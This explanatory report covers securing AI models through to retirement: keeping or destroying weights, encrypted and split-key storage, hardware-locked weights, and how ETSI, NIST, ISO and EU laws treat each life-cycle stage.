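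A frontier model with dangerous abilities is a harder case, because a thief and an investigator would both have good reasons to want it. A developer can withdraw such a model without destroying it. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to pull Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was back in service within weeks, which would not have been possible if Anthropic had deleted the weights.

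Destroying the weights also has limited benefit, because the developer would still have the code, data and know-how to train a similar model. The developer has good reason to keep the weights if it protects them as well after retirement as before, as measured on a scale such as RAND's security levels. If it can't afford to, or is going out of business with no suitable successor, it should destroy them.

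Some dangerous models may never reach the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's preservation promise covers an unreleased model only if the company uses it significantly in-house, so it would be free to destroy one it had barely used.

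The developer of a retired open-weight model should keep its own copy of the weights. It can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded, so destroying its own wouldn't take anything away from attackers. The developer would also lose a trusted original to compare with altered versions and to use when studying newly discovered flaws. There is a stronger case for destroying unpublished checkpoints, because the developer may have the only copies, and they could contain personal data or abilities that it removed before release.

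### Encrypted storage and split keys

An owner who isn't ready to destroy a model can make it hard to use. The simplest way is to encrypt the weights, store them on offline drives and keep the key elsewhere. The key could be kept in a hardware security module. The IETF's draft internet standard *PKIX Key Attestation* (2025) defines this as a physical device that safeguards and manages secrets.

Offline storage can fail without anyone noticing. Drives deteriorate, and losing the only key has the same effect as a cryptographic erase. The clinic would need at least two drives and should occasionally decrypt each copy on an isolated machine and check it against the original hash. It must also keep a machine that can run the model, or at least the software and instructions for setting one up.

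Splitting the key prevents one person from opening the archive alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the owner hides the key in the equation of a curve and gives each holder one point on it. For a key that any two of three people can recover, the curve is a straight line:

*y* = *K* + *a* × *x*

Here, *K* is the key and *a* is a random number. If *K* is 5 and *a* is 3, the holders get the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two holders can work out the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0. One holder can't, because a line through a single point can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

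A larger group gives more protection against loss. Suppose five people hold shares, any three can recover the key, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing their share over ten years. The owner loses the key only if at least three shares disappear:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

With a single holder it would be 10%. The same calculation applies to theft if each share has a 10% chance of being stolen. The holders should work in different organisations, or at least different departments, because one manager could pressure five subordinates. Splitting gives no protection once the holders have combined their shares and decrypted the weights.

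### Review dates

A review date stops temporary storage from becoming permanent through neglect. The owner should decide in advance what happens if nobody holds the review. The clinic's classifier should be destroyed by default, because the privacy risk continues while the reasons for keeping it expire. Automatically deleting a frontier model that may matter to an investigation would be reckless, so a missed review should instead alert someone outside the team.

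The review can be short. The clinic needs to know whether a complaint or legal hold is still open, whether anyone has used the archive since the last review, and whether new extraction methods have made the weights riskier to keep.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

Encryption can also restrict which machines may run a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in hardware-protected environments, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is mainly for developers who must put their models on customers' machines. Without it, a developer has no technical way to enforce its contract after the weights leave its own data centre (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

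The weights arrive encrypted, and the program that will run them requests a one-time challenge from a key broker. The machine's processor then produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact program running, as does its graphics processor if the developer requires it. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates. It releases the decryption key only if everything matches the developer's conditions, and encrypts the key so that only that program can open it.

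For a retired model, the developer could tell the broker to refuse every ordinary request and release the key only to an approved investigation machine. This would work for weights that had always stayed encrypted outside protected hardware, but it wouldn't restrict access to an unencrypted copy made earlier.

Evidence that the standard works in practice is limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs both sides in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, so passing them doesn't show that a particular machine is secure. Pogorelec also notes that one can't tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from a chip, and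 researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind.

Hardware can also become obsolete during long storage. If the developer approves only one type of processor, and its manufacturer stops supporting it after ten years, the broker may have no trustworthy machine to release the key to. The developer would have to approve new hardware before the old hardware became obsolete, or keep a separate recovery key, which would also need protection.

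## Which standards and laws apply at each stage

Most rules written for the security of AI systems are voluntary. They apply only if an organisation chooses to follow them or a customer's contract requires them. The main laws with security rules for AI are the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, and most of the relevant duties begin in December 2027 or later. Data protection law already applies in the EU and the UK. It requires a clinic to keep patients' data secure and to keep it no longer than necessary, whether the data is in a filing cabinet or an AI system.

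The table shows the stages for which each instrument has specific provisions. A dash means that only general requirements, or none, apply at that stage.

| Instrument | Date and status | Force | Development | Use | After support ends | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, December 2025 | Voluntary | 57 provisions | 13 provisions | One of those 13, on systems that can't be updated | 2 provisions |
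| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | — | Safe phasing-out (Govern 1.7) |
| NIST SP 800-218A | July 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Fixing vulnerabilities | — | — |
| NIST SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Proposed August 2025 | Underlying controls bind US federal agencies | Planned | Planned | — | Underlying controls cover accounts and drives |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | — | General outcome on managing assets |
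| ISO/IEC 5338 | 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | — | Disposal process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | Voluntary | — | Yes | — | Deletion of models and keys |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicles) | August 2021 | Voluntary, supports a binding UN rule | Yes | Yes | Notice to customers | Decommissioning requirements |
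| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2024, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Law for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | — | A voluntary code covers stored weights |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 2024, main duties from December 2027 | Law for products with digital elements | Yes | Yes | Published end date | Users can erase data and settings |

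### From a UK code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 began as British guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for developing AI securely, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government then drafted its code of practice and consulted on it. It reported that 80% of respondents supported the plan, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. It published the code on 31 January 2025 with the stated aim of taking it to ETSI.

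In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced TS 104 223, a technical specification with 13 principles. Making it a European Standard required a formal approval procedure, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries while upgrading the specification (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026).

The new status mainly creates obligations for those national bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies still don't have to follow it. The catalogue entry for Estonia's edition of the ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

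The standard covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, in systems meant for real use, but it isn't designed for academics who build models only for research (ETSI, 2026). Under the UK code, companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope and are referred to separate codes for ordinary software and for company boards. A business that only resells models could therefore fall outside the AI code even though it controls files on their way to the clinic.

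### Requirements and recommendations in EN 304 223

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The requirements bind only an organisation that wants to say it conforms. Counting each provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall" gives these totals:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
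| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The four design principles cover staff training, secure design, threat assessment and human oversight. Training has to suit each person's job, so the clinic's receptionists and engineers would need different courses. Developers must manage the risk from unneeded functions. If the clinic's model could read images but the assistant only handled text, the engineers would have to address this extra route for attacks, perhaps by blocking image uploads. When a developer finds a threat it can't fix, it must tell the operator, and the operator must tell users.

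Designing a system for human oversight, so that people can easily check its output, is only a recommendation. But if the clinic relies on a receptionist to catch bad booking changes, it must build technical measures that help the receptionist catch them.

The development principles cover assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing. The clinic would have to repeat safety and security evaluations on the model it downloaded rather than rely only on the supplier's results. If it chose a poorly documented model, it would have to justify the choice in writing, add safeguards and share the explanation with users. It would also need an incident plan, a recovery plan and a public way to report vulnerabilities. Using independent security testers is only a recommendation.

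One of ETSI's development requirements is that non-public training data be present only in training and development environments. This is hard to apply to a model that memorizes its training data. The clinic could keep its 50,000 letters in those environments and still put weights containing parts of them on the live server and the bedside device. The standard doesn't explain whether memorized text counts as training data in the wrong place. It also recommends, but does not require, checking whether users can reverse-engineer training data from a model's outputs, which would help the clinic find such text.

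Deployment has one principle, which is mostly about communication. The operator must tell users how the system will use and store their data, what it can't do well and how it might fail. Helping users during and after a security incident is recommended but not required.

The maintenance phase has the highest proportion of recommendations. Apart from the duties on updates, the only requirement is that operators log what the system and its users do. The standard recommends analysing those logs, for example to detect drift, but does not require it. A clinic could therefore meet the requirements in that principle without ever checking its logs for signs that its assistant was becoming obsolete.

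Both provisions in Principle 13 are requirements, but the one on decommissioning doesn't mention keys or weights. A few strict rules can achieve more than many vague ones, but these two are vague.

### How an assessor would check conformance

EN 304 223 names a companion document, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. Without an agreed method, each assessor has to decide what evidence is enough. To check whether the clinic had securely deleted its letters, one assessor might accept a screenshot of an empty folder, while another might ask to see an attempt to restore a backup.

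When an assessment takes place also matters, because a model can change after an audit. On 27 January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and supports the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system reaches the market. For the clinic's assistant, this could mean rerunning a set of injection tests after every retraining. The method suits live systems better than retired ones, because a retired system produces no new measurements even if a forgotten checkpoint remains on a laptop.

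SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI released TS 104 033 in June, which sets baseline security requirements for the machines that train and run models. A planned report, TR 104 159, will apply the general principles to generative AI and cover deepfakes, confidentiality and copyright.

### NIST and ISO/IEC documents

NIST gives its advice in several documents. The broadest is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Under item Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risk. This gives the clinic a reason to assign someone to retirement planning, but the item doesn't specify what to do with a checkpoint or a key.

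SP 800-218A, from July 2024, is more specific about development. It adds AI practices to NIST's existing framework for secure software, such as checking training data before use and protecting weights from unauthorised access or changes. It is written for organisations that produce models or build systems with them, so it is more useful to the clinic's engineers than to the people who later dispose of the system.

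In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays that would adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI. They would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, which requires them to disable accounts that are no longer needed and to sanitize storage media. An organisation that applies these controls to its AI assistant's account will close part of the gap in the AI standards, but it will miss the account if its inventory lists only human users.

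The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. One of its three areas is securing AI systems, and the other two are using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is organised by security function, such as protecting or detecting, rather than by stage of a system's life. ETSI's *A world first* reports that ETSI has mapped its requirements to this profile and to Singapore's guidelines, which should help companies avoid duplicating work.

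ISO/IEC 5338 comes closest to a full set of life cycle processes. It adapts established system and software processes to AI and includes disposal. It describes how to organise AI work in general, so its users also need a security standard. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to help organisations address security threats to AI systems, but it was still a draft in 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard. The certificate shows that the company has a functioning management process within the audited scope, but not that a particular model is free of backdoors or that anyone has erased an old model.

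### Guidance for running a system, and rules for vehicles

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. The US National Security Agency published it in April 2024 with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its recommendations include protecting the network, checking a model before use, and automatically and irretrievably deleting components such as models and cryptographic keys once a process that exposed them has finished.

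That wording is more useful to the clinic than ETSI's because it covers both models and keys. It also applies before retirement. If engineers decrypt a copy of the weights for a test, they should delete that copy when the test ends, not wait until the clinic replaces the assistant. But the guidance is voluntary and includes no test of whether the deletion worked.

Carmakers have older and more developed rules. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. It treats the end of support and decommissioning separately because people keep driving cars after the manufacturer stops updating them. Manufacturers need a procedure for telling customers that support is ending.

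The standard is voluntary, but it helps manufacturers meet UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to have a cybersecurity management system before they can get approval for a vehicle. In the EU, this requirement has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Neither document was written for AI models. A model for recognising road signs that attackers can fool is a cybersecurity problem under these rules, but one that fails to recognise a newly introduced sign may not be.

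### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Where relevant, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article has no separate rule for deleting a model, so a regulator who wanted to apply it to retirement would have to argue that "life cycle" includes that stage.

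A provider, in most cases, is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The clinic could also be a provider, because it built an assistant for its own use. Whether Article 15 applies would then depend on what the assistant does. BSI (2026), the British standards body, gives AI in medical devices as an example of a high-risk system. To qualify, the AI must be the regulated product or a safety component of it, and the product must need an outside assessment under EU law. The bedside device might meet these conditions, but an assistant that only moves appointments probably doesn't. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including sorting patients in emergency care.

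The EU changed the dates in 2026. The law firm Garrigues reports that the amending regulation came out on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, days before many of the original duties would have begun. Another firm, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which is where Article 15 is. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, gives two new dates:

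- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

If the bedside device is a high-risk medical device, the second date applies. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the change doesn't suspend the Act. ComplexDiscovery notes that other duties kept their August 2026 date, when the EU's AI Office also gained its full enforcement powers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

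Companies will need a way to show that they meet Article 15. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. A regulator then has to show that the company does not meet them. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, has drafted a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, numbered prEN 18282. It is easy to confuse with EN 18286, which BSI describes as a possible route to presumed conformity with the Act's rules on quality management.

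EN 304 223 doesn't give a company that presumption. ETSI describes the standard as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has published a document mapping it to them. This should help a developer prepare, but a certificate for EN 304 223 wouldn't prove that a high-risk system complies with Article 15.

### Duties that already cover the largest models

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if the developer of the clinic's 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

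6 × 8,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about 7% of the threshold. The clinic's original supplier would probably have no duty under Article 55 for this model, while the developer of a leading commercial model would.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its security chapter asks companies to keep protecting the weights of a systemic-risk model, even after the service closes, until they have securely deleted them or made them public. This is one of the few rules that deal directly with weights kept after retirement. But it is aimed at a handful of developers, and no similar text covers a small model fine-tuned on patients' letters.

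### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, so manufacturers rather than the clinic have most of the duties, such as fixing vulnerabilities during the support period. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This reporting duty includes products sold before the Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, so it may lead to warnings about older equipment.

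The Cyber Resilience Act is more practical than the AI Act about the end of a product's life. Users must be able to remove all their data and settings permanently and easily, and the instructions must explain how to decommission the product securely. A smart speaker that kept its owner's Wi-Fi password after a reset would probably not comply. It is less clear whether "data" includes what a model on the device has learned from its owner, such as weights adjusted using recordings that the manufacturer has since deleted.

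Manufacturers are still waiting for some of the standards that support the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had opened the approval process for 17 of them. For some categories of important products, a manufacturer that doesn't apply such standards in full will need an outside assessment.

The two EU laws also overlap. If a high-risk AI system is covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the required level of protection. This doesn't apply to medical devices that fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts free software published outside any commercial activity, so it may not cover some open-weight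 models.

### Which frameworks include decommissioning

Batzolis and colleagues compare twelve earlier frameworks, only two of which cover decommissioning. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because seven of the twelve are research papers. The other five come from institutions, and two of those cover decommissioning. The five are NIST's classification of attacks on AI, ENISA's framework, ETSI's standard, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques, and Google's Secure AI Framework.

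The comparison also leaves out several documents that cover the end of a system's life. Batzolis and colleagues used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 in a different part of their study but didn't rate them in this comparison. It also omits ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/SAE 21434, which both include disposal or decommissioning. It would be more accurate to say that many frameworks mention this stage but very few give detailed security instructions for it.

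### Early decisions and late paperwork

In the same study, Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into two groups. Decision-shaping provisions influence choices such as which data to collect, while evidence-producing provisions call for documents, logs or reports. Of the 11 provisions for the data and model-building stages, 10 were decision-shaping, while all 22 provisions for later stages were evidence-producing.

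The people who collect training data are supposed to give the model's developers records of where it came from, but Batzolis and colleagues point out that no outside body checks that those records are complete before training begins. They conclude that a company could make unverified decisions early on and still complete all the later paperwork. At the clinic, the log could be perfect even if the original model contained a backdoor from its training data.

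The classification is the paper's own, and it acknowledges that other analysts might assign some provisions differently. Its evidence-producing group includes the AI Act's article on human oversight, which requires providers to design systems so that people can supervise them. That article could just as well count as decision-shaping. The early count is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing. Two of those duties, on summarising training data and testing against attacks, are among the early provisions, so at most 9 of the 11 early provisions could be decision-shaping.

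A few changes like these would not remove the contrast. A stronger objection is that the early stages will have some enforcement, though Batzolis and colleagues describe it as absent. The AI Act's rules on training data for high-risk systems will be binding, and a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Regulators may find it hard to inspect decisions made years earlier inside a laboratory, but they will still have the power to act on them.

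### Missing tests and missing evidence

Rules for retirement are especially hard to enforce because they rarely include a test. An assessor can easily check ETSI's requirement to publish hashes, but the standard has no equivalent check for its requirement to "securely delete". An assessor can use NIST's SP 800-88 to check how someone sanitized a drive, but not whether a model retains information from a letter in its training data or whether an old key still works.

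There is also little evidence about whether following any of these documents leads to fewer incidents. EN 304 223 has existed for only a year, and organisations don't consistently report attacks on their AI systems. Suppose 5% of organisations that ignored a standard had a serious incident each year, compared with 2.5% of those that followed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about

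(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

organisations in each group, all observed for a year. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance. Even then, organisations that adopt standards early may already be more careful than the rest, so a lower incident rate wouldn't prove that the standard caused it.

### The case for broad rules

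The lack of detail is partly deliberate. ETSI wants one set of minimum requirements for developers, operators and data custodians in every industry, and argues that this makes compliance cheaper and systems easier to use together. A rule written for a frontier laboratory could be useless to a clinic with one engineer. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. If a standard had approved an unlearning method in 2025, organisations might still be using it after researchers had shown how to recover the deleted text. NIST made a similar choice when it removed most techniques from SP 800-88.

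Broad rules can be useful to a buyer even when no law requires suppliers to follow them. The clinic doesn't have the staff to negotiate 72 security terms with a supplier, but it can put one line in the contract requiring the supplier to meet EN 304 223. The supplier then has a legal duty to the clinic. Large customers can do the same, and a supplier that changes its practices for them will probably do so for all its customers.

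These are good arguments for having a baseline, and for moving technical methods into guides that experts can revise more often, but they don't explain why the baseline leaves out things that almost every AI system has. ETSI could add weights, checkpoints and credentials to its decommissioning provision without naming any technique. It could also require someone to try the old keys after the system is retired to check that they no longer work, which a small clinic could do in an afternoon.
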